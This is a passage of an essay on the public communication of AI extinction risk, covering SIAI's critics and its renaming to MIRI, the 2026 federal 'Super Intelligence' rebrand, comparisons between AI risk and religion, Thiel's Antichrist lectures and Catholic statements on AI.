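If each listener who gains adds 2 units (g = 2) and each of the others subtracts 1 (l = 1), the talk helps when more than a third of the listeners gain. In an audience of 1,000, 400 people who gain add 800 units and the other 600 subtract 600, for a net gain of 200. If only 200 people gain, they add 400 units and the other 800 subtract 800, for a net loss of 400. If each disappointed listener also puts off one acquaintance, l doubles to 2, and the talk helps only if more than half the listeners gain.

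A few very valuable recruits can reverse the result. If five of the 200 people who gained go on to become researchers or large donors, each worth an extra 100 units, the loss of 400 becomes a gain of 100, even though four listeners in five left with a worse opinion of the subject. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate was lower for general readers, at one recruit per 1,000. That recruit would have to be worth an extra 400 units to offset the loss, as much as 200 ordinary converts. Among readers used to strange ideas, he estimated one per 100, which would give ten recruits who each needed to be worth only an extra 40.

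Rare losses count in the same way. If one of the 800 is a senior AI researcher whose help would have been worth another 500 units, the gain of 100 turns back into a loss of 400. SIAI and its critic disagreed largely about who these exceptional people were. Vassar's reported view amounts to setting l at zero, which makes any talk that convinces anyone worth giving. Multifoliaterose told commenters he was fairly certain that SIAI was driving away the people it most needed.

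Nobody had measured any of these quantities, and SIAI was badly placed to guess them because it heard from recruits but not from people who lost interest and left. In *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, another LessWrong discussion, one participant asked about readers who had come to the site from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and never returned. He doubted that anyone could estimate their number.

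The value of a rare recruit also depends on what the cause needs. Two brilliant mathematicians can transform an institute with a handful of staff, but they add only two votes to a campaign for a law. The case for alarming most of the audience to find a few helpers was therefore much stronger in 2010 than it is now for an organisation that wants governments to stop AI development.

### Karnofsky's criticism and Muehlhauser's answer

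In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute (SIAI) to donors. Much of his post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, is about how to build AI safely, but in one part he asks whether SIAI was "the kind of organization we want to bet on". He gave so much weight to competence because SIAI was attempting something nobody had done before, and donors could not judge it by whether the method had worked elsewhere.

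Karnofsky had read a very large share of what SIAI had published and had found no clear answer to his main objections. Because SIAI existed partly to raise awareness of the danger, he took this as evidence against its general competence. He also thought that such important claims should have attracted more impressive endorsements if SIAI had argued them well. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He could find no public statement from either that agreed with SIAI's specific views, and after watching them speak he suspected that they disagreed.

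SIAI's confidence in its own reasoning bothered him too. Its supporters often implied that they were more rational than other people, and he wanted to see achievements to match, such as successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations. He worried that this belief protected the institute from criticism. When outsiders rejected its arguments, SIAI seemed to blame their reasoning rather than improve the arguments. Greg Burch had made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky in 2001.

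Karnofsky also raised the theft of $118,803 from SIAI in 2009, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget that year. A donor who cannot follow the theory can understand the accounts, and will reasonably use them to judge how careful SIAI's people are, though the theft is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, had seen a draft and commented that the complaints were generally either correct or ones that SIAI had not answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this admission as a significant point in the institute's favour. In July Muehlhauser published *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, in which he conceded that the arguments were often vague and that SIAI lacked good endorsements, mainly because it had not tried very hard to get them. He wrote that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality. SIAI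 had won judgments against the two former employees who took the money, had recovered several thousand dollars, and now had at least three staff members checking the accounts.

He defended the institute on other points. He considered the leading AI textbook's discussion of Yudkowsky's work more impressive than a celebrity's name on the donations page. He also argued that rationality predicts success only weakly, so the institute's lack of riches and prizes proved little. That is a reasonable point, but outsiders still have no easy way to check the institute's claim to superior reasoning, and it would do better not to make the claim if it cannot support it.

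Muehlhauser's most useful point was that Bostrom's institute and SIAI could divide the work. The institute was part of Oxford and could bring credibility through peer-reviewed papers, university press books and conferences. SIAI was freer to find unusual people by doing odd things, such as the Harry Potter story, which had caught the attention of mathematicians. In the model's terms, one organisation could keep l low among academics while the other looked for rare recruits. Bostrom separately made a similar point and added that a university base makes it easier to reach policymakers and the media.

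Karnofsky's own views are partial evidence against the 2010 argument, because he distrusted the institute but still thought that reducing existential risk was a promising cause for donors. However, he had studied the subject for a long time, and judging charities was his job. Someone who hears a single radio interview has less opportunity to separate the cause from the speaker. His criticism also did not ruin the institute. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

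### Skynet, HAL and Ray Kurzweil

Splitting the work between a respectable institute and an odd one helps only if listeners can tell them apart, and many people classed all talk of dangerous AI as science fiction. In 2009 one supporter, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov, tried to take advantage of this by setting up a website called "Terminator Salvation: Preventing Skynet", after that year's film about a military computer at war with humanity. He filled it with serious essays on friendly AI, including one by Yudkowsky.

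Roko, a LessWrong member, discussed the site in *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet*. He thought the link with fiction was probably unhelpful but the publicity was probably worth it. In his experience, clever people listened politely to the argument about AI and then changed the subject. He suspected that most people copy the opinions around them, as they had with recycling and unplugging phone chargers. He therefore wanted to know how a whole society changes its mind.

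The commenters raised several objections to this. One feared that publicity would tie the cause to "nut jobs" and lose it the attention of rational people. Another asked what the public would do if it were convinced, since concern for the environment had led many people to unplug their chargers but had done little to reduce carbon dioxide. A third thought everybody already knew the story in which AI kills us, just as they knew the ones about meteors and aliens, but lacked a chain of reasoning that made it probable. This commenter predicted that funding agencies would respond to a warning against building Skynet by saying "ok, we won't fund Skynet" and carrying on as before.

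That last objection is the most serious, because it applies even if the film brings in millions of visitors. Skynet fights people as a rival tribe would, while the advocates feared a machine merely indifferent to people. Researchers who are sure they are not building a hostile robot can accept everything in the film and still see no reason to change their work.

In January 2011 NPR, the American public radio network, broadcast a report on SIAI, and a LessWrong member posted it for discussion in *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI* (arundelo, 2011). The report opened with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One commenter laughed that the reporter had quoted *Terminator* and then immediately explained how much the staff hated people doing that. The report's only quotation from Yudkowsky included the phrase "intergalactic civilization", which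 made another listener cringe because they thought it sounded too much like science fiction for even the brightest of NPR's audience.

Someone else in the thread thought this depended on the audience. They said an institute that wanted AI researchers to take it seriously should never have put "Singularity" in its name. But hardly anyone in the general public would read an academic treatment of friendly AI, while many would read about a superhuman AI destroying an intergalactic civilisation. Another suggestion was to present the danger alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons, which already worried people in government.

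The word "Singularity" also caused difficulty because many people associated it with Kurzweil, who had popularised it in his books and used it for a future of steadily accelerating progress that he mostly welcomed. A LessWrong commenter reported that academics often could not distinguish SIAI from Singularity University, a Kurzweil venture that charged $25,000 for a two-month course and had a poor reputation among them. Others said they were embarrassed to say SIAI's full name, and one had started calling it "an artificial intelligence think-tank" instead. SIAI was partly responsible for the confusion, since it featured Kurzweil at its summits and its supporters cited him as an endorser. It gained some of his fame, but academics who thought him naive assumed that SIAI agreed with him.

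### A name that says less

Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit in December 2012, and as part of the deal SIAI agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January. In the institute's market research, researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also recommended a general name because an organisation's work can change. MIRI answered the objection that the new name did not describe its work in any detail by calling this "a feature, not a bug" and pointing to the bland names of university laboratories.

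A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a new website that reflected a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Its home page featured the institute's research and research advisers. MIRI was now presenting itself to the people likely to build AI, the audience Karnofsky had said it was failing to engage.

Reactions to the new name on LessWrong were mixed. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one reader found "machine intelligence" less worn than "artificial intelligence", and another disliked the change but suspected this was nostalgia. Somebody proposed testing for nostalgia by imagining that the institute had always been called MIRI and had just decided to rename itself the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Probably few people would welcome that change.

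The new name avoided an unwanted association but lost any hint of a warning. A stranger could reasonably assume from it that MIRI builds intelligent machines. Mathematicians considering a job there will read further before they apply, so the confusion matters little in recruiting. It matters more in a newspaper, where a reader who sees the name beside a demand to halt AI research may take the institute for an industry body.

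We can't tell whether the new name improved MIRI's standing, because much else changed at the same time. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Muehlhauser's years as director, 2011 to 2015, with making the institute more professional and improving its reputation with donors. During those years, MIRI changed its name, turned to research and improved its relations with AI researchers. Better financial controls and clearer papers would probably have helped even if it had kept its old name.

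### "Safety", "beneficial" and the lack of tests

Advocates also changed what they called their work. In 2001 it was "Friendly AI", a name that sounds childish. When Nate Soares took over MIRI in June 2015, he told readers in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* that it studied "technical problems of long-term AI safety". "Beneficial" became common in the same period, helped by a conference of AI researchers in Puerto Rico in January 2015. MIRI had already said in a 2013 announcement that its mission was to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society".

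The words "safety" and "beneficial" probably appealed to researchers because they gave little offence. Engineers who build bridges and aircraft work on safety without anyone thinking them hostile to bridges, and a person can study AI safety while believing that extinction is very unlikely. "Beneficial" gives even less offence, because nobody campaigns for harmful AI. But both words are so broad that a company could use them honestly while doing nothing about the danger that worried MIRI. A company that stops its chatbot from insulting customers is working on safety, and one that uses AI to find new drugs is working on beneficial AI.

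Claims about which label works best have mostly rested on impressions. MIRI's announcement gave no figures from its market research, and in any case asking researchers where they would feel comfortable working does not measure what they would believe. A better test would give randomly chosen groups the same warning under different names and compare how much each group trusted it and what policies it supported. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports the closest thing to a public test, a September 2026 YouGov poll in which 53 per cent of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" the better term for the technology and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence". The poll measures taste, and probably familiarity, but not whether either term makes people more or less afraid.

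### When the government took the word

The poll came about because President Trump wanted to rename AI. In his executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, he told federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition, due on 28 November according to a calculation in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

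Lawler attributes the change to a backlash against AI itself. Leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared that public anger about AI and data centres would slow the technology down, and they wanted a name without the bad associations. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, began calling data centres "super intelligence factories". The government hoped the new term would reassure the public, though it was as grand as the name MIRI had dropped thirteen years earlier, in 2013, which had embarrassed some of its sympathisers.

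The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" creates a difficulty for advocates, who had kept "superintelligence" for machines that far surpass people, as in the title of Bostrom's book. Until Congress changes the law, the order's term means whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That includes a program that recommends films. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised the conflict between the two meanings six days before Trump signed the order.

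Suppose an advocate tells a public meeting that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. In the older sense of the word, this is a serious claim about a machine that would outthink everyone there. To somebody who learned the term from a federal website, it is plainly false, since people control film recommendations and spam filters every day. That listener will think the speaker is exaggerating and, if multifoliaterose was right, will think less of the cause. The term is two capitalised words in the order and usually one word in the industry, but both sound the same when spoken.

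Proposals for new laws can be misunderstood in the same way. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress at the start of December to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, such a ban would cover every AI program in the country, so an opponent could describe it that way, citing the federal government's terminology.

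The new usage had not spread far by then. Giella found a State Department page that announced an effort on "Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models that have reached or nearly reached superintelligence. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, still used "superintelligence" in the advocates' sense when he warned that people could hardly keep control of a system 1,000 times smarter than they are. Trump, who had called anyone still saying "artificial intelligence" the enemy, said on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it.

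The older meaning may well survive outside federal offices, and the grander name could even make some people more nervous. For now, though, speakers cannot know which meaning an audience has in mind. The 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction avoided the problem by using only the ordinary term "AI". Advocates who need to single out the most dangerous systems can describe them as machines that outperform people at nearly all mental work, without using the label.

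## Comparisons with religion and responses from religious people

Critics continued to say that people who expect superintelligence have invented a religion, even after the institute dropped "Singularity" from its name. The early advocates had a separate worry, that religious people might campaign against AI or against those making predictions about it. By 2026, an atheist had called the fear of AI a cult, and a pope had told the public to take the fear seriously.

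### A story with a familiar shape

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world: a feeling of not belonging in this world, a longing for a heavenly replacement, and a bodily change that lets people live there. He found all three in popular books about robots and AI.

Geraci's main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes them as believing that the trouble with the world is the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies, and that technology will very soon overcome these limits. In their view, people will copy their minds into machines, simulate the dead so accurately that the copies count as the same people, and turn the universe into one enormous thinking computer. Kurzweil himself called his work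 a "spiritual quest". Geraci contrasted these writers with Japan, where Shinto finds spiritual power in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rocks, and where priests performed rituals for new factory robots. He concluded that a society's religious background influences which stories about robots it finds attractive.

In his 2000 essay *One Half of a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared the expectation that computers would soon overwhelm everything else, perhaps around 2020, with ideologies that taught historical predestination. Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric, argued in *A Superlative Schema* (2007), on his blog Amor Mundi, that technology enthusiasts had turned God's three traditional attributes into engineering goals, with omniscience becoming superintelligence, omnipotence becoming enhanced bodies and very long lives, and perfect goodness becoming material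 abundance. He objected mainly on political grounds, because he thought these dreams drew attention away from the science, health care and public investment that produce real improvements. He called the enthusiasts a "Robot Cult". One commenter agreed with much of this but did not want the label applied to everyone who thinks human-level AI is possible this century and extremely important.

Most of these writers had in mind people who were hopeful about AI, but the programmer Maciej Cegłowski applied the comparison to those who warn about it in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said the AI in Bostrom's book has all the attributes of God and is either benevolent or the Devil. He said believers must act at once because the fate of the world is at stake, and added, "And of course, they need money!" He counted four ways in which superintelligence offers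 immortality, from medical nanotechnology to persuading whoever runs our simulated universe to restore a backup. He also mocked the "comic-book ethics" in which a few lone heroes save everyone.

Yudkowsky had supplied material for that last charge. In the meteorite remark that offended multifoliaterose, he also said that a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the task of recognising "another Eliezer Yudkowsky" if one appeared. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* quotes him as saying that he knew of nobody else at present who could take over the project. He may have meant only that the work needed a rare combination of talents, but he can easily sound like a prophet planning his succession.

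Thelot (2026) revived Geraci's comparison in *The AI Apocalypse*, applying it to people who predict that AI will destroy us and citing a list of failed dates for the end of the world. The early advocates also have a record of failed dates, since every date that Yudkowsky gave in 1999 for a seed AI or a nanotechnological war has passed. When Michael Anissimov asked his readers to give at least 5 per cent of their income to reducing existential risk, one replied, "Harold Camping called, he wants his crazy back", referring to a radio preacher who had announced a date for Judgement Day. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, reported the exchange and compared Anissimov's Singularity to Marx's communism.

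The resemblance is much closer for people who look forward to superintelligence than for people who warn about it.

| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | People who warn of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit minds and then die | Companies are building minds that nobody can control |
| What ends the present world | God | The progress of technology | The first uncontrolled superintelligence |
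| Is the outcome fixed? | Yes | Yes | No, people can still prevent it |
| Who survives | The righteous, in new bodies | Everyone who uploads | Everybody or nobody |

The most important practical difference is whether people can change the outcome. Someone who believes that God or evolution has already determined the outcome can only prepare for it. The advocates ask for research, money or laws because they want people to change it. Yudkowsky told Scientific American that good outcomes are possible but need hard work, and that it is false to tell people they are on course for "great and wonderful times".

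### Shape, motive and truth

People who call AI risk a religion may mean that the story is structured like a religious one, that its believers accept it for religious reasons, or that it is false. They often move from one of these claims to the next without giving an argument.

The story about AI partly resembles a religious one, as does almost any warning of a large disaster. Someone who had worked out that an asteroid would hit the Earth would also predict the end of the world, rely on a few experts, demand urgent action and ask for money. The more specifically religious features, such as eternal life and the return of the dead, come from the hopeful side of the story. A person can reject all of them and still think that an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone.

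Motives are harder to establish. Earlier in his talk, Cegłowski asks whether something about very clever minds leaves them open to "religious conversion about AI risk". The question is fair, since many of the first advocates had hoped for immortality and wanted the Singularity before they feared it. Yudkowsky's early trust in superintelligence looks like faith, but he gave up that hope in 2002, which wishful thinking rarely leads people to do. Fear can also be attractive, because a person who foresees the end of the world becomes very important. None of the critics could measure how many people believed for which reason. Geraci didn't need to, since he was describing what the books had in common with older traditions and why the public found them appealing.

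Geraci also declined to say that the predictions were false. He wrote that they shape public discussion "whether or not they are plausible". John Horgan went further in the *Scientific American* interview, calling the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy and asking Yudkowsky why that view was wrong. Yudkowsky answered, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people." He asked Horgan to imagine an AI that repeatedly improves itself. If each improvement makes a bigger one possible, the AI's ability will climb steeply, but if each makes only a smaller one possible, the process will fizzle out. Which happens depends on facts about algorithms, whether or not the people worrying about it are escapists.

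He is right, but a religious-looking movement can be weak evidence that its claims are false if false alarms attract such movements more often than real dangers do. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and 80 per cent of real dangers and 90 per cent of false alarms attract a devoted following, seeing one should lower that estimate only to about 9 per cent. If the figures are instead 20 and 80 per cent, the estimate should fall to just under 3 per cent. Nobody has measured these rates. The first pair is probably closer to the truth, because nuclear weapons are a real danger and have inspired much preaching about the end of the world.

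The comparison with religion is more useful for deciding whom to trust. Cegłowski recommends judging a strange argument partly from the outside, by asking what kind of people believe it and what believing it does to them. This is sensible for someone without time to check the reasoning. If people hold a view because it comforts them, their confidence should count for little, though the view may still be correct. The outside case against AI risk was stronger when nearly all the believers knew one another from the same mailing lists. It has weakened as prominent AI researchers with no connection to those lists have reached similar conclusions.

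Cegłowski used inside arguments as well as the outside view. One is that people who cannot build a secure webcam have no hope of programming ethics into a machine that rewrites itself. This is a good objection to plans to build a friendly superintelligence, but it does not reassure a listener who expects somebody to build a superintelligence anyway, and it is close to the advocates' own reason for being afraid. He also called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That was largely true in 2016, but researchers can now test AI systems for deception and other misbehaviour.

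### Scripture jokes and a protest

Advocates knew early on that their ideas resembled religion, and they joked about it. After the Extropians spent part of September 1998 arguing about Vinge's concept, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity debate*, retold the argument in the style of the King James Bible, beginning with "In the Beginning was the Singularity". In his version, each man sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession. Vinge the mathematician finds it unknowable, and Hanson the economist expects it to arrive "at a rapid but knowable pace". The "watchers of memes" decide that it is "but another apocalypse meme". Yudkowsky also teased himself, as a man who exalted the Singularity because he loved intelligence. The joke would have been clear to members of the list, but not to a stranger who found the page and saw a teenager writing scripture about a machine.

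He used religious language in earnest in the plan he published fifteen months later, which included a Silicon Crusade and talk of evangelism and the "holiness" of creating a new mind. This language suited the recruits he wanted, since people who give up a career for a cause like to feel that it is sacred, but it also helped the critics.

In January 2002 James Hughes, a sociologist and fellow transhumanist, circulated a paper on the politics of transhumanism. He wrote that most extropians believed in a "millennial apocalyptic" called the Singularity, a "techno-Rapture" for alienated and relatively powerless enthusiasts. He added that it appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action, and that it would probably wipe out everybody outside the technical elite. On 6 January Yudkowsky objected on the Extropians list that the one paper Hughes had cited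 for the idea's religious origin mentioned the Singularity only in passing and offered no evidence. He noted that centuries of stories about winged angels had not stopped the Wright brothers from flying. Believers gave specific technical arguments, he argued, so a critic had to show that these were insufficient before saying that only religious fervour could explain the belief.

He also took the remark personally. He wrote that such a charge was "extreme fighting words" among "scientifically literate aggressive rationalists". He answered the claim about collective action by asking, "What are we doing here at the Singularity Institute, knitting sweaters?" He could remember only two people, one of them den Otter, who openly wanted to save themselves and leave the rest behind, and he said that such people soon ended up on the margins.

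The protest is a sound reply to what Hughes wrote, because longing for something does not make it impossible and Hughes had not engaged with the technical case. But sincere, detailed technical arguments can be badly wrong, and the people who make them are often the last to notice. In January 2002 Yudkowsky still trusted the general approach he would reject before the end of the year. A reader who suspected that hope had led him to believe more than his reasoning supported would have been right, even without being able to say where the mistake was.

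### Cult checklists and Roko's post

By 2010 LessWrong held regular meetings, many members admired its founder, and newcomers were told to read a very long series of his essays. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* suggested that enthusiasm for the Singularity would count as a cult under some definitions. Another replied that Wikipedia listed seven sets of criteria for cults and that the movement did not come close to meeting any of them, even though anti-cult activists had every reason to make them broad.

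A third commenter then applied two of the lists to LessWrong. The sociologist Eileen Barker's list has six warning signs, including separation from outsiders, dependence on the group for one's view of reality, and leaders who claim divine authority. The commenter thought LessWrong met most of them. Many members trusted Yudkowsky's conclusions without being able to follow the mathematics, and some had arranged to have their bodies frozen after death partly on his advice. The commenter thought LessWrong also met most of the signs on Shirley Harrison's list, because Yudkowsky believed he had a special mission and some members felt superior to their families.

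A fourth member checked the same items and disagreed, finding that two to four of Barker's six applied, only one of them strongly, and that two to six of Harrison's applied weakly. Most members had not signed up for freezing, and people who argued against it received good ratings from others. The strongest match was that the leaders were firmly set on a goal, which is true of any serious campaign. In response to the suspicion that Yudkowsky was enriching himself, this member offered to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky's pay proved far above that of similar researchers. Somebody found in SIAI's tax return that he had received $88,610 in 2008, a comfortable salary in a town where the median income was about $69,000, but too little to be a plausible motive for founding a cult.

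The two reviewers used the same lists and knew the same website, so the results evidently depend a great deal on who fills in the lists. The lists describe groups, and the number of items a group meets doesn't determine whether it is right about AI.

In July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko suggested on the site that a future superintelligence, even a well-meaning one, might punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky replied furiously, deleted the post and banned the subject, because he thought the idea might harm people who dwelt on it. Roko left the site. To outsiders this sounded like religion, because an almighty being would condemn those who had heard the message and failed to act, and the leader had forbidden his followers to discuss it. The ban also made the idea famous as "Roko's basilisk".

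In the August thread, a newcomer who accepted that existential risks deserved more attention called the episode an "extreme PR disaster". The newcomer said that a stranger who read about it would be irrational not to suspect "some loony cult thing". The same commenter now hesitated to post on the site and regretted losing one of the few members who could write for ordinary readers. Another long-time reader now thought SIAI less likely to succeed and seriously considered whether Yudkowsky had gone mad. These are only two people, but both were sympathetic and well informed, and the deletion made them trust SIAI less. Leaving the post up would probably have done less harm, since few people had heard of it.

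### Attempts to sound less like believers

One way advocates tried to weaken the comparison with religion was to give probabilities. A LessWrong commenter who had donated to SIAI argued that observers called its supporters a cult because they jumped from saying that disaster might happen to acting as though it would. He asked for an estimate, such as a 1 per cent chance within 20 years, and the reasoning behind it, so that others could check it. Estimates looked less like prophecy, but when advocates multiplied small probabilities by the trillions of people who might live in the future, critics made these calculations part of the accusation. Cegłowski called "Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" the hallmark of AI alarmism, and said that they could justify almost any strange behaviour.

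Inviting critics worked better, at least with people who were already paying attention. One participant in the 2010 thread was reassured that other critics came forward as soon as one had spoken up, though someone replied that cults can have critics too. Multifoliaterose, who had accused Yudkowsky of making extinction more likely, continued to publish there. Karnofsky credited the institute for its willingness to admit its faults. People who had only heard about Roko would not have known about any of this.

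Plainer vocabulary is the easiest of these measures to adopt. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he had stopped using "Singularity" because people used it to mean too many incompatible things. Yet Cegłowski gave his talk three years after the institute had also dropped the word, and he was criticizing Bostrom, who writes in a sober style. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk in June 2026. Plainer words may have kept some listeners from dismissing the subject immediately, but no one has tested this, and they clearly did not end the comparison with religion. The resemblance comes mostly from the prediction itself, so advocates cannot remove it while they still believe the prediction.

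### The Antichrist lectures

The investor Peter Thiel, whom SIAI's supporters had once named to Karnofsky as an endorser, made the plainest religious attack on the people warning about AI. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rises to power before the end of the world. According to USC Dornsife, the ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian-themed group, hosted the lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco for technologists and futurists. Recordings leaked, and an AFP report in SpaceDaily quotes Thiel as saying that the modern Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Eliezer Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg.

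Thiel argues that because nuclear war, climate change and AI threaten everyone, frightened people will turn to a single world authority for protection. A ruler who wanted total power could then obtain it by promising peace and safety. Thiel told the *New York Times* that such a ruler would "talk about existential risk nonstop", in an interview that Lonsdale quotes with approval in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. In Thiel's view, people who demand treaties and moratoriums are therefore building what that ruler would need. He calls them "legionnaires of the Antichrist", as Fortune (2026) reports, but he regards them as naive and does not think they know what they are building.

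Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and met resistance from institutions there. He has also made the case in two co-written essays in *First Things*, a conservative religious journal. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the second, which Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe. That essay draws on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a charming humanitarian who offers each church what it has always wanted. Lichtenberg says this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, a founder of the surveillance company Palantir and an early backer of many AI companies. He also thinks the theology rules out debate, since nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with servants of the Antichrist.

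The second criticism is sound. The first is a reason to be careful with Thiel as a witness, but it does not refute him, just as Yudkowsky's youthful hopes do not refute Yudkowsky. A serious worry remains even without the Antichrist. An authority strong enough to stop AI research everywhere would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and anyone who wants a worldwide halt has to explain who would enforce it and who could restrain the enforcers. An agreement between states that included inspections would need much less power than a world government, though more than any state now accepts over its computers.

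In 1999 Yudkowsky feared that televangelists would want to ban AI, but Thiel later used religion against people who wanted a ban. Thiel spoke to a small invited audience and received a lot of press coverage, which does not amount to a religious movement.

### What the Vatican has said

Catholic Church officials have discussed extinction from AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note by the heads of two Vatican departments that Pope Francis approved in January 2025, mentions researchers who fear that AI could threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself", and says this danger "demands serious attention". The note raises the danger in its discussion of autonomous weapons, and it describes the misuse of AI by malicious people as more immediate and pressing.

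A few paragraphs later, the Vatican officials make their own comparison with religion. They warn that people who look to AI as something greater than themselves risk creating a substitute for God, which is idolatry, and that such people end up worshipping humanity. This resembles Cegłowski's complaint about engineers who imagine building a god. He used it to dismiss the danger from AI, but the Vatican officials rightly saw no conflict between warning against idolatry and taking the danger seriously in the same document.

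Francis's successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, to AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of an encyclical on workers' rights in the Industrial Revolution, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) reports that he took "direct aim at the power of Big Tech".

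In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) objects above all to a few companies controlling the data, the computers and the rules. He defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" as responsible care and asks for strong laws and independent oversight. He wants to "disarm" AI, meaning to free it from military and commercial competition and from monopoly, but says this does not mean rejecting the technology. He also criticises people who work on alignment, arguing that giving machines good values is not enough if a small group chooses the values and the rest of society cannot debate them. Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint about SIAI's designers more than two decades earlier. Leo also criticises transhumanism, the movement the first advocates came from, for treating human limits as defects and promising a purely technical "salvation".

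The encyclical disappointed some people who worry about extinction. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* compares it unfavourably with the 2025 note and suggests that the head of an AI company would rather read a lecture about water consumption. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Häggström would gladly have overlooked the encyclical's other faults for the sake of an alliance against reckless developers, but he thought Leo's failure to discuss superintelligence as an existential risk at all was a worse flaw.

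On LessWrong, a reader of *Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI* proposed that Leo did not focus on extinction because an AI that kills everyone is hard to reconcile with Christ's return. This is probably wrong, because the officials who wrote the 2025 note also believed in Christ's return and still discussed the end of humanity. Leo's choice of anniversary suggests the simpler explanation that he was writing in a tradition concerned with labour and power, which did not cover extinction.

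Pope Leo came closer to the advocates in the autumn. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, pointed out in mid-September that he had been talking about a pause long before the latest uproar. On 28 September, on the flight home from France, he told reporters who asked about fears that AI could destroy the world that experts' concerns should be taken seriously and were not "fake news". The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) describes this as an apparent rebuke of President Trump, and adds that Leo criticised technology executives who want no guardrails. He was careful about his tone, but Dulle (2026), in *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*, reports that he also said "we can't just sit back".

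A month later, Pope Leo urged governments to move towards a ban on autonomous weapons. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes his message, in which he preferred a reliable system to a very powerful one "whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". Leo was writing about weapons, but an advocate of stopping superintelligence could use the same sentence unchanged.

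### Other faith leaders and the October 2025 statement

Some American evangelicals had reached a similar position before the encyclical. In May 2025 the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump, whom they supported. They welcomed AI that would cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. MIRI makes a similar distinction, but Trump was unlikely to listen to MIRI.

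On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. *Transformer* quoted Benanti as saying that superintelligence must not proceed "without sufficient oversight".

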